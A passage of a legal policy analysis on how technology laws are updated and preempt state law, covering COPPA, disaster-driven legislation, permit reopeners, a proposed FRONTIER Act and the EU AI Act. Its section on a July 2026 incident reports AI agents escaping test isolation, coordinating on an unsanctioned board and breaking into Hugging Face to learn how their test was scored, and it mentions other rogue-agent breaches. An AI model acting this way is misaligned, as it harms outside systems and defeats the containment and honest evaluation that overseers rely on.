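The other fixed limit concerns what a company knows. A service aimed at children must always comply, but a general-audience service must comply only if it has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting information from a child. A company that avoids learning its users' ages may therefore have fewer duties than one that asks. The FTC can bring cases against companies that plainly did know, and it can treat part of a general service as aimed at children, but it can't replace the actual knowledge requirement with a test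 of what a company should have known.

The broad wording elsewhere in the act has lasted better. In 2009 Schwartz worried that "website or online service" would not cover new digital platforms, but the FTC has since applied those words to phone apps and internet-connected toys. It can't reinterpret the age limit of 13 in the same way.

Congress has come close to changing both limits. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a package that would have protected teenagers under 17 and replaced the actual-knowledge test with a broader one. The House never voted on it. Senators Ed Markey and Bill Cassidy reintroduced their part of it, known as COPPA 2.0, in March 2025. A House version followed late that year that would preempt state law much more broadly, again tying stronger protection for teenagers to preemption. Neither version had become law by the end of 2025.

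### How courts read "inconsistent"

COPPA bars states from imposing liability that is "inconsistent with the treatment" of the same activities under the federal law. Those words could be read to stop states from going beyond COPPA's requirements. The leading decision against that reading is the Ninth Circuit's *Jones v. Google, LLC* (2023).

Several children sued Google and the owners of popular YouTube channels under the laws of six states, alleging that the companies had tracked them without a parent's consent. Both sides agreed that such tracking would violate COPPA, which does not let individuals sue. Google argued that allowing the same complaint under state law would undo that limit. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the case.

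The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that a state law is inconsistent only if it contradicts the federal one or obstructs its purpose, and that a state may offer its own remedy for conduct that federal law already forbids. Google's reading would have preempted every state claim about children's online privacy, making the word "inconsistent" redundant. The court asked the FTC for its opinion, and the FTC agreed that Congress had not meant to exclude the states.

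*Jones* concerned state claims that matched the federal rule. The court did not decide how far a state may go beyond that rule for children under 13, but its reasoning helps states because it allows state laws that "supplement" federal ones.

Teenagers are an easier case because COPPA doesn't cover them. For that reason, the trial judge in *Jones* had offered to let the plaintiffs continue on behalf of users aged 13 to 16. When Congress failed to raise the age limit, some states protected teenagers themselves. New York, for example, now restricts how online services use the data of anyone under 18, though it largely relies on the federal rules for children under 13.

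| Law | Who can change its central rule | What got stuck | What states could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECPA | Congress, though a court partly overrode it | Weaker protection after 180 days | Restrict their own police further |
| CAN-SPAM | Congress | Marketers need no consent | Punish deception, but not require consent |
| COPPA | FTC for most details, Congress for the rest | Age limit of 13 and actual-knowledge test | Add remedies and protect teenagers |

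### What to put in the statute and what to leave to rules

Congress should decide questions that depend mainly on values, such as how much harm is serious enough to regulate, who owes a duty and what penalties apply. It should leave facts about technology to agency rules and set the purpose and limits of those rules, as the courts require when Congress delegates power.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk mixes political judgments with technical forecasts. Its thresholds for casualties and property damage are political judgments about how bad a disaster must be, and they can stay in the statute, perhaps with an adjustment for inflation. The list of ways a model might cause such a disaster is a technical forecast, and the sponsors revised it between June and July. Congress could end that list with a catch-all, as it did in COPPA, for any other kind of incident that the Under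 Secretary determines could cause harm on that scale. The definition of a critical safety incident needs a similar catch-all.

The statute could also set a maximum reporting deadline of 72 hours and let the Under Secretary require faster reports of some incidents, such as the theft of a model. The agency could then shorten the deadline in light of experience, but an official who disliked the law could not extend it to a month.

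COPPA's actual-knowledge test shows the risk of basing a duty on what a company knows. If an AI law required precautions only once a developer knew that its model had a dangerous ability, developers would have an incentive not to test. The statute should therefore require developers to look for dangerous abilities, and rules should specify the tests.

Opponents of this division can fairly object that an agency with the power to update a rule can also weaken it. COPPA partly addresses this by listing protections that the FTC's rule must contain, including notice and parental consent, which the FTC could add to but not drop. An AI statute could list the required parts of a safety framework in the same way. It would still need a deadline for each review, because an AI agency that took as long as the FTC did with the review it began in 2019 would be regulating models several generations old.

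The preemption clause has to be in the statute, and its reach should match the power to update. Schwartz points out that some of the 2003 amendments on credit reporting displace state law only on the "conduct required" by a federal provision, rather than on the whole subject, so a state could still act on identity theft in ways the federal provision did not address. An AI clause worded this way would displace more state law only as the federal rules grew, as would the narrow definition of "covering" suggested for the railroad clause.

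Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act is broader because it bars states from regulating whole subjects. If the bill keeps a fixed list of reportable incidents, it should at least let states require reports of incidents the list leaves out.

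## Disasters and incidents as triggers for new law

Congress often rewrites safety law after a disaster, whether or not the old law had a review clause. For example, it made credit freezes free after the Equifax breach. But some disasters lead to a statute within weeks while others lead to nothing, so legislators and agencies have also tried writing triggers for revision into the rules. These triggers have a mixed record, mostly because the official who decides whether to reopen a rule can usually choose not to.

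### Four accidents and what followed

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, and by the summer of 1962 a Senate committee had removed much of the substance of his bill. That July, the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had kept a sedative called thalidomide off the American market. The drug had caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. President Kennedy signed a strengthened bill on October 10.

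Before the 1962 law, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected, and Kelsey had held thalidomide back by repeatedly asking for more data. The law required companies to wait for the FDA's approval and also to prove that their drugs worked.

On September 12, 2008, a commuter train ran a red signal in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The engineer had been texting. Both chambers of Congress had already passed rail safety bills, and they agreed on a final version within three weeks. It required major lines to have automatic train control, which stops a train if the engineer misses a signal, by the end of 2015. As the deadline approached, the railroads were far behind and warned that they would have to halt passenger trains and some chemical shipments. Congress gave them until 2018, with extensions to 2020, and the railroads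 finished in December 2020.

The Colgan Air crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009. The captain reacted wrongly to a stall warning, and investigators also raised concerns about fatigue and training. Victims' families lobbied Congress for a year and a half. The resulting law required the Federal Aviation Administration to write new rules on pilots' rest and required most new airline copilots to have 1,500 hours of flight time. It also ordered a shared database of pilots' records, which the agency set up by rule in 2021.

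In February 2023 a Norfolk Southern train carrying vinyl chloride derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Nobody died in the derailment, but officials evacuated residents and burned the chemical. Senators from both parties introduced a rail safety bill within a month, and a committee approved it in May, but the full Senate never voted on it.

Some of its ideas, including the two-person crew, returned in the House transportation bill of 2026. In July Shelley Moore Capito, the chair of a key Senate committee, said she was leaning against attaching a contentious rail safety measure to any short-term extension of transportation law (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*). On September 2 President Trump signed a stopgap law that extended existing transportation policy and left the long-term bill for later (Jeans-Gail, 2026, *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail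 News Roundup*).

| Accident | Time until Congress passed a law | Time until the main changes were in place |
|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide (U.S. news, July 1962) | Under 3 months | Under a year for new drugs, decades for some older ones |
| Chatsworth (September 2008) | 5 weeks, including the president's signature | 12 years |
| Colgan Air (February 2009) | 18 months | About 4 years for flight hours, 12 for the records rule |
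| East Palestine (February 2023) | No law after three and a half years | Not applicable |

Ohio acted much faster than Congress, requiring two-person crews on freight trains within two months of the derailment. It could do so because no federal rule covered crew size at the time. Under a ceiling like the FRONTIER Act's, a state that suffered an AI disaster could not respond with its own audit or reporting law.

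### Why some accidents change the law

The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls such accidents "focusing events". In *After Disaster* (1997) he describes them as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or suggest greater harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and officials learn of the event at about the same time. Industry therefore loses its usual advantage of learning about a problem first.

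A disaster puts a subject on the agenda, but Birkland found that what happens next depends heavily on which groups are organized to use the disaster to seek changes. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers came to Congress with proposals for reducing future damage. There was no comparable group of advocates for hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief.

His account fits three of the four cases well. Kefauver's bill and the rail bills existed before the accidents, and the Colgan families built an unusually persistent campaign. East Palestine is harder to explain, because reformers there had a bill, a committee majority and backing from leaders of both parties. The lack of deaths and the railroads' opposition probably both mattered. The bill's two-person crew requirement may also have hurt its chances, since it gave opponents an old dispute to fight over and the derailed train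 already had three people on board. We can't tell from four cases which of these factors mattered most.

An accident can also change what lawmakers will accept on preemption. Congress had been stuck for more than a decade on oil spill legislation, partly over whether a federal law should displace state liability rules. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which let states impose additional liability. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), however, the Supreme Court held that this provision did not protect Washington's own rules for operating tankers from preemption.

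### Do these laws fit only the last accident?

Critics of disaster-driven law say that legislators fix whatever is in the news and ignore what the fix costs or what might go wrong next. Their best example is the mandate for automatic train control, which federal regulators estimated in 2010 would cost about twenty times as much as its safety benefits were worth. Train control would have prevented the Chatsworth crash, but railroads might have saved more lives by spending the money on something else.

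The Colgan law's best-known requirement, 1,500 hours of flight time, would not have kept either pilot out of the cockpit, because both had well over that. Similarly, thalidomide was a safety failure, but the most important new requirement in 1962 was proof that a drug worked. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that this requirement more than halved the number of new drugs without making them noticeably better. Other researchers have disputed his conclusion.

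These laws often fit the last accident less closely than critics suppose. Advocates used the accidents to pass proposals they already had, some good and some poorly matched to the cause. A standing procedure for investigating an accident before changing the rules could help the new rules fit the cause, provided that it also requires someone to decide whether to change them.

### Reopeners in permits and settlements

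Pollution law has used reopeners for decades. A Clean Water Act permit lasts no more than five years, but the agency that issued it can change it earlier if new information would have justified different terms at the start. EPA's regulations say the agency "may" determine whether such grounds exist and, if they do, "may" modify the permit, so it can decline to do either. If a permit expires while a timely renewal application is pending, its old terms usually continue until the agency acts.

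Clean Air Act operating permits have a stronger trigger. If a new federal requirement starts to apply to a major polluter whose permit has at least three years left, the agency must reopen the permit and finish the process within 18 months after the requirement is issued. Anyone can check the dates to see whether the trigger has occurred.

A company that pays to clean up a hazardous-waste site wants a promise that the government won't sue it again. The Superfund law, which governs these cleanups, generally requires that promise to include a reopener, which lets the government sue over conditions that were unknown when EPA certified the work complete. Under EPA's standard settlement terms, EPA decides whether the new facts show that the cleanup no longer protects people or the environment.

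The *Exxon Valdez* settlement shows how such a clause can fail. In 1991 Exxon agreed to pay the United States and Alaska $900 million for environmental damage, and up to $100 million more for harm that the two governments could not reasonably have anticipated. They could claim the extra money between September 2002 and September 2006. In August 2006 they asked for about $92 million to deal with oil still on the beaches. Exxon disputed the claim, and the governments dropped it in 2015. It is difficult to prove that lingering oil was unforeseeable after a known spill, and the agreement gave the governments nothing automatically while the dispute continued.

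### Recommendations that require a reply

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents but has no power to write rules. When it sends the Secretary of Transportation a safety recommendation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, either with a timetable for carrying it out or with reasons for refusing.

Regulators investigating an accident may have to decide whether their own rules contributed to it, which gives them a reason to blame the operator. Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s to reduce this conflict of interest.

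But a duty to reply is a weak trigger for new rules. The NTSB began pressing for automatic train control after a 1969 collision in Connecticut, and regulators spent most of the next four decades studying it or explaining that it cost too much. Congress required it only after Chatsworth. The NTSB's fact-finding and continued support for the proposal probably helped Congress move so quickly, but its recommendations alone had not changed the rule.

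### The July 2026 break-in and Congress

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

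According to Ripon Advance, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The sponsors had drafted most of their proposal before the event that drew attention to it, as had the sponsors of the laws passed after thalidomide and the Chatsworth train collision.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves, and President Trump called warnings about the technology a "hoax" (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed preempting the states if the federal standard was too weak.

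Legislators also disagreed about what to fix. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing program in the Energy Department. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted powerful models to have a "kill switch" and the Department of Homeland Security to have the power to order shutdowns. Senator John Kennedy's narrower bill would leave companies in control of the switch. He planned to ask the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but he said a broader AI bill was impossible before the midterms and unlikely in the lame-duck session (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

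The break-in was a rather weak focusing event by Birkland's criteria. It was sudden and suggested that worse could follow, but it left no bereaved families, and few members of the public could see what it had damaged. In that respect it looks more like East Palestine than Chatsworth. Congress also had several rival plans, whereas in 2008 both chambers had passed a bill before the Chatsworth crash. Still, less than five months had passed by the start of December, and the Colgan law took eighteen months.

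On November 16, before Congress had acted, California sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would probably allow a similar suit based on general law.

### What the FRONTIER Act does after an incident

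The bill covers four kinds of "critical safety incident": unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. The Hugging Face break-in would most likely count as a loss of control if the model was above the compute threshold. However, the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer might argue that it never lost control because it could have switched the agents off at any time.

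Under the U.S. House text, the developer would have 72 hours to report the incident to the Under Secretary, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. State attorneys general who had signed up would also get the reports. Congress would receive only a yearly summary with anonymous, aggregated figures, starting by January 1, 2028. The summary could tell members, for example, that developers had lost control of models six times, but not which federal requirement had failed to prevent it.

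After an incident, the Under Secretary may order a very large developer to obtain a new assessment. If new information undermines an earlier favorable finding, a licensed assessor must also file a supplemental report on its own initiative within seven days. The developer then has 21 days to send the Under Secretary its response and the assessor's opinion of that response. These short deadlines apply only to very large developers.

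An assessor could lose its license after an incident. The Under Secretary must write rules under which the license is revoked if models the assessor verified turn out to lack acceptable protection, unless the assessor had found the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The license matters more because the bill makes licensed assessors immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". If the Secretary issues a provisional order on March 1, the developer has until March 11 to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses no later than April 15. A final order issued on April 12 lasts until July 11, unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding.

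It is less clear whether the break-in would have justified such an order. The Secretary would have to find a present or impending "foreseeable and material risk" that the model would materially contribute to a catastrophe, but would not have to show that a catastrophe was likely. The agents' attack on another company might meet that requirement, though the developer could reply that the attack was mainly aimed at finding out how a test was scored. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, as the Office of Lori Trahan highlights in its summary. Under the bill, the administration could not have used export controls for that purpose, as it did with Fable 5, though it might have claimed a different reason for using them.

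All these powers apply to a particular developer, assessor or model. Even a renewed emergency order would leave the framework requirements and section 9's bar on state law unchanged, and the Under Secretary would have no duty to reconsider the requirements.

Outsiders could petition the Under Secretary to change the requirements, since federal law lets anyone petition an agency for a new or amended rule. The law sets no fixed deadline for the agency to respond, and EPA took almost four years to refuse a 1999 petition to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that judges can review such refusals, but judges normally give the agency considerable leeway.

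### A workable incident reopener

The event that triggers a review has to be much less severe than a catastrophe, or the review will come too late. It could be a final emergency order, a death or serious injury to which a frontier model materially contributed, or a model's unauthorized entry into another organization's computers. The Hugging Face break-in would meet the last test without any argument over the meaning of "loss of control".

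A trigger set too low would keep the rules permanently under review. By mid-October OpenAI alone had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The statute could combine incidents with similar causes into one review. It could also allow several near misses to trigger a review, since several failed attacks of the same kind may reveal more than one successful attack.

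An independent board should decide whether the trigger has occurred and investigate the cause, with the power to demand records. A similar federal board for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, was set up in 2022 and investigated major intrusions, including a 2023 breach of Microsoft's email systems. But it was part of the Department of Homeland Security and could not compel testimony. The department dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese attacks on phone companies.

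Congress should therefore create the AI board by statute and give its members fixed terms. That would offer only limited protection, since President Trump removed a member of the NTSB in 2025. As a backup, the attorneys general of any five states could start the review if the board had too few members to act or failed to decide within 30 days. The attorneys general would already be receiving the incident reports.

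The board would have 90 days to publish its findings, including any gap in the federal requirements and the subject it concerns. It would also have to consider how the same weakness could cause a different kind of harm, so that the resulting rule doesn't fit only the last accident. The Under Secretary would then have 180 days to amend the requirements or explain, with evidence, why they already deal with the gap. This deadline is realistic because the bill allows the same amount of time to write the first set of requirements. An emergency order could restrict a dangerous model in the meantime.

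If the Under Secretary missed the deadline, section 9 would stop applying to the subject the board had identified. The federal requirements would stay in force as a minimum, and states could add to them until an amended federal rule took effect. A court would uphold a refusal to amend only if substantial evidence supported it, the same test suggested earlier for state petitions.

If this clause had been law in July 2026, the board's report on the break-in would have been due in mid-October and the Under Secretary's decision in mid-April 2027. If the board had found that developers were not isolating agents properly during tests, and the Under Secretary had done nothing, California could have required outside inspections of that isolation starting in April 2027. The board would have identified the subject California could regulate, so a judge would not have had to decide whether the federal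 rule was outdated.

### Keeping companies willing to report

A reopener gives developers a new reason not to report incidents, because a report could lead to stricter federal rules or new state laws. Delayed reporting is already a concern. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

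The FRONTIER Act's penalty for failing to report an incident is up to $1 million a day, so hiding one for three months could cost about $90 million. That would be a serious fine for a small developer, but a company with billions in revenue would perhaps accept it. Congress could set the maximum as a share of revenue instead, and let the review start whenever someone uncovers a hidden incident.

Aviation takes a gentler approach. Since the 1970s, pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will usually waive the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. Federal law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits. An AI statute could reduce penalties for prompt reports and keep the investigating board's conclusions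 out of court, while leaving injured people free to prove the underlying facts.

It also shouldn't rely on developers alone. The bill lets members of the public report incidents, but it says only that the Under Secretary "may" review their reports. Review should be mandatory when a report comes from an organization whose systems were attacked. Hugging Face, for example, would have had good reason to file a report even if OpenAI had not filed one.

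Developers could fairly complain that one company's mistake might expose all of them to new state requirements. But the federal requirements also apply to every large developer, because a weakness in one company's safeguards may exist in the others'. Careful companies could limit their exposure by helping the board find the cause of the incident.

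## The EU AI Act: delegated acts and review dates

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also limits what member states may add to a common rule. The Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, keep the rule current by amending certain parts without new legislation. Either the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments vote, can block an amendment. The Commission may raise or lower the compute threshold for the most capable models, but it does not appear to have done so as of December 2026. Meanwhile, the EU rewrote other parts of the Act through ordinary legislation in under eight months.

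### What member states may add

The Act rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU replace differing national rules with common ones. Under the Act's first recital, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. They keep their powers over national security and may give workers stronger protection when employers use AI.

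Member states can't even enforce the common rules for general-purpose models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, confirms that the Commission alone supervises these models. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, state attorneys general could sue developers.

Article 114 lets a country adopt a stricter rule only if it has new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment and the problem is specific to that country. The Commission has six months to answer, which it can sometimes extend to twelve, and the rule is approved if it doesn't answer in time. This default approval resembles the automatic waiver in American chemical law, and the requirement that the problem be specific to the country resembles the railroad law's test for local hazards. Few AI risks would meet that requirement.

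In return for giving up their own rules, member states get a vote in the Council on the common rule and on changes to it, whereas American states have no vote on a federal regulation.

### How a delegated act becomes law

A delegated act is a measure by which the European Commission amends or supplements "non-essential" parts of an EU law. Under Article 97 of the Act, the Commission first consults experts named by each member state. It then adopts the measure and sends it to Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object. Either can extend that period by another three months. If neither objects, the measure takes effect. A threshold adopted on February 1, 2027 could therefore become law in early May, or in early August after an extension.

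Objecting to a delegated act is hard because Parliament needs a majority of all its members, now 361 of 720, so an absence in effect counts as a vote against objecting. The Council needs a qualified majority of governments. In July 2022, 278 members of Parliament voted to object to a delegated act that classed some gas and nuclear investments as sustainable. The objection needed 353 votes, so the act went through, even though it was one of the EU's most disputed climate measures.

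The Commission may use this procedure only for the provisions listed in Article 97. These include the compute threshold and the criteria for classifying models, but not Article 55, which contains the main duties of companies with the most capable models. A delegated act can therefore change which companies must test their models, reduce the models' risks and report serious incidents, but it can't add to those duties.

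### The threshold and the models below it

Those duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of capacity, would pass that threshold in about 29 days.

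Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds, and add benchmarks and other indicators, when developments such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make this necessary to reflect the state of the art. The FRONTIER Act directs the Under Secretary to consider almost the same factors, but permits only increases.

However, the EU wording leaves open whether the threshold should rise or fall. More efficient training is a reason to lower it. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise it as those models improve. A model could then drop out of the class because its rivals had overtaken it, even though it was still just as useful to someone making a weapon.

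The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria are in an annex to the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the model's size, its training data, the computation used, the kinds of input and output it handles, its test results, its autonomy and its number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission may also update these criteria by delegated act.

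The Commission could use this power to designate the model imagined earlier, which in 2029 needs only 3.7 × 10^24 training operations to match a dangerous 2026 model, without changing the threshold for anyone else. The company could ask for a reassessment after six months.

### A power that renews by default

The Commission's power to amend the threshold lasts five years from August 1, 2024. The Commission must report on the delegation at least nine months before that period ends, which means by about the start of November 2028. The power then renews for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the end date. Either may also revoke the power at any time.

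This expiry date works differently from a sunset on preemption. The Commission can keep updating the threshold unless Parliament or the Council ends that power. Even then, the threshold and the limits on member states would remain, and changing the threshold would take new legislation.

The Act also has a calendar of reviews, set out in Article 112 of the European Commission's text.

| When | What the Commission must review |
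|---|---|
| Every year | The lists of banned practices and high-risk uses |
| By August 2, 2028, then every four years | Whether to add high-risk areas, extend transparency duties or strengthen supervision |
| By August 2, 2029, then every four years | The Act as a whole |
| By August 2, 2031 | Enforcement |

The yearly review leaves out the compute threshold and the duties on the most capable models. The first scheduled review that clearly includes them is due in August 2029, five years after the Act entered into force. Even then, the Commission doesn't have to propose amendments unless it considers them appropriate, and Parliament and the Council generally can't start EU legislation themselves.

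### Two years with the same number

*Scope and objectives*, a European Commission page, calls the AI Act "easy and quick to adapt". The threshold has been an early test of that description.

In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief EU governments on plans to update the threshold for "systemic" AI models, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the classification. The Act already lets a company argue that its model should be exempt from the classification, but only in exceptional cases.

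That October the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, released six outside studies on general-purpose models. In one, *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of estimating training computation, one based on the hardware used and the other on the size of the model. They also discussed how regulators could check a company's figures and find undeclared training runs. They recommended adjusting the threshold through regular reviews, with continuing assessment by regulators and experts. Another of the studies proposed treating a model's number of users as a sign of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*.

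The Commission therefore had technical advice and political pressure for a change. But an internal list from February 2026 showed that it had given lower priority to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). LexisNexis' summary of the same list, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), put a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. In April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although dozens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The official text of July 27 still set the threshold at 10^25, and no draft of a new number seems to have followed.

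There was a case for waiting, because companies had prepared for the existing number and the Commission could enforce the rules on models only from August 2, 2026, according to Euronews's *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission also had to write basic procedures first. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft rules on how it will evaluate models and conduct cases that may end in fines.

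The delay has also mostly caused the Act to cover too many models rather than too few. Covering too many costs companies money and spreads the regulator's staff thin, but it is less dangerous than leaving a capable model out.

Still, a duty to act "when necessary" has no deadline, which makes it harder to enforce in court. The EU's 2012 law on biocides, such as disinfectants and insect repellents, required the Commission to adopt a delegated act by December 13, 2013, with criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline because it wanted to study the economic effects first. Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court held that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, nearly four years late. A government that sued over the AI threshold would first have to prove that a change was necessary.

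### Guidelines and a code that can change faster

The Commission has used less formal tools much more readily. In July 2025, two weeks before the duties on general-purpose models began to apply, it issued guidelines on which companies those duties cover. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported that the guidelines were partly a response to companies' complaints about the burden of the law.

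Guidelines don't bind the courts, but they can change the law's practical reach. For example, guidelines set the point at which a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the original developer's duties. For models with systemic risk, a draft set that threshold at a third of 10^25 operations, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The final version generally uses a third of the computation that went into the original model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, this raised the threshold tenfold, from about 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25, and Parliament and the Council had no power to veto the change.

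The code of practice sets out the duties in detail. Independent experts drafted it with companies, researchers and civil society groups, and it appeared in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show this another way.

Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must reassess their safety frameworks at least every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate, for example after a serious incident. This requirement is a working example of the incident-triggered review that the FRONTIER Act lacks, although it applies to a company's framework and not to the code itself.

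The Act sets no comparable schedule for the code. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must encourage updates "as appropriate", and the Commission must evaluate the code "regularly". The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU by formally approving it. The Commission now only publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. As a result, a revised code should be easier to adopt but will carry less legal weight.

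Broad wording helps a code last, but it can leave companies unsure of what to do. In October 2026, more than a year after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still addressing how to interpret the code's commitment on who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risk.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

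The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. Parliament and the Council signed it on July 8, 2026, and it took effect on July 27, six days before most of the Act's rules for high-risk AI were due to apply. The Omnibus postponed those rules to December 2, 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

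The delay arose because standards bodies had not finished writing the technical details that the EU AI Act relied on, and member states had not finished appointing regulators. If the licensing of assessors under the FRONTIER Act ran late, Congress would face the same pressure to postpone the duties that depend on it, while section 9 stayed in force.

A postponement can also have lasting effects. A type of high-risk system that reaches the market before the new date is generally exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, so a sixteen-month delay exempts more systems. A member state probably could not fill the gap with its own rules, because the Act is in force even though these duties don't yet apply.

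The Omnibus also loosened some duties. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently, only to take measures that support that understanding. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must also adopt delegated acts that limit requirements already covered by equivalent product-safety law. These acts must not reduce the overall level of protection. The Commission has no such deadline for using its power to update the compute threshold.

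But legislators also tightened the Act by banning AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, starting December 2, 2026. The ban was not in the Commission's proposal. Legislators added it after users of xAI's Grok chatbot produced large numbers of such images around the start of 2026. The Omnibus cites the yearly review of banned practices, but that review probably didn't prompt the ban. The duties on the most capable models stayed the same throughout the process.

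Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they allowed more time without fixing the Act. People who want stricter rules could make a similar complaint. A legislature facing a deadline finds it easier to move the date, as Congress did with the internet tax ban, than to decide whether the rule is right.

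### What Congress could copy

Congress can't copy the veto. In the leading case, *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let either chamber of Congress overrule the Attorney General's decisions to let particular immigrants stay in the United States. The House had used it against Jagdish Chadha in 1975. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Justice White, dissenting, counted nearly 200 other provisions at risk. Two weeks later the Court affirmed rulings against vetoes of agency rules, including a veto that required both chambers to vote.

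A clause letting the House reject a new compute threshold would therefore be void. A clause copying Article 97, so that the agency's power renews unless one chamber objects, would almost certainly be void too.

The Congressional Review Act complies with *Chadha* because the president must sign the resolution, or Congress must override a veto. Presidents rarely agree to cancel their own administration's rules, so the Act mostly works against rules left by a predecessor. Its effects also last longer than those of an EU objection. If Parliament objects to a threshold, the Commission can revise it and try again. If Congress canceled a cut in the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, the Act would bar the agency from reissuing substantially the same rule, even if smaller models had become much more dangerous. An AI statute could exempt threshold rules from that bar.

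Congress can lawfully delay a rule while members decide whether to pass a law against it. The FRONTIER Act already delays threshold changes by at least 180 days, which gives members about as long as an extended EU objection period.

The power to designate individual models is the EU tool most worth borrowing. The statute could list the criteria, give the developer notice and a chance to respond, and let a panel of scientists recommend a model for designation. The Under Secretary wouldn't have to follow the panel's advice, but the statute could require a published answer within 90 days.

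A code of practice could also work, but the agency would need to keep the final say because courts are wary of letting private groups write binding rules. The agency could accept the code as one way to meet its requirements and update it more often than it could update a regulation. The regulation would still have to set the minimum duties, since a company can decline to sign a code.

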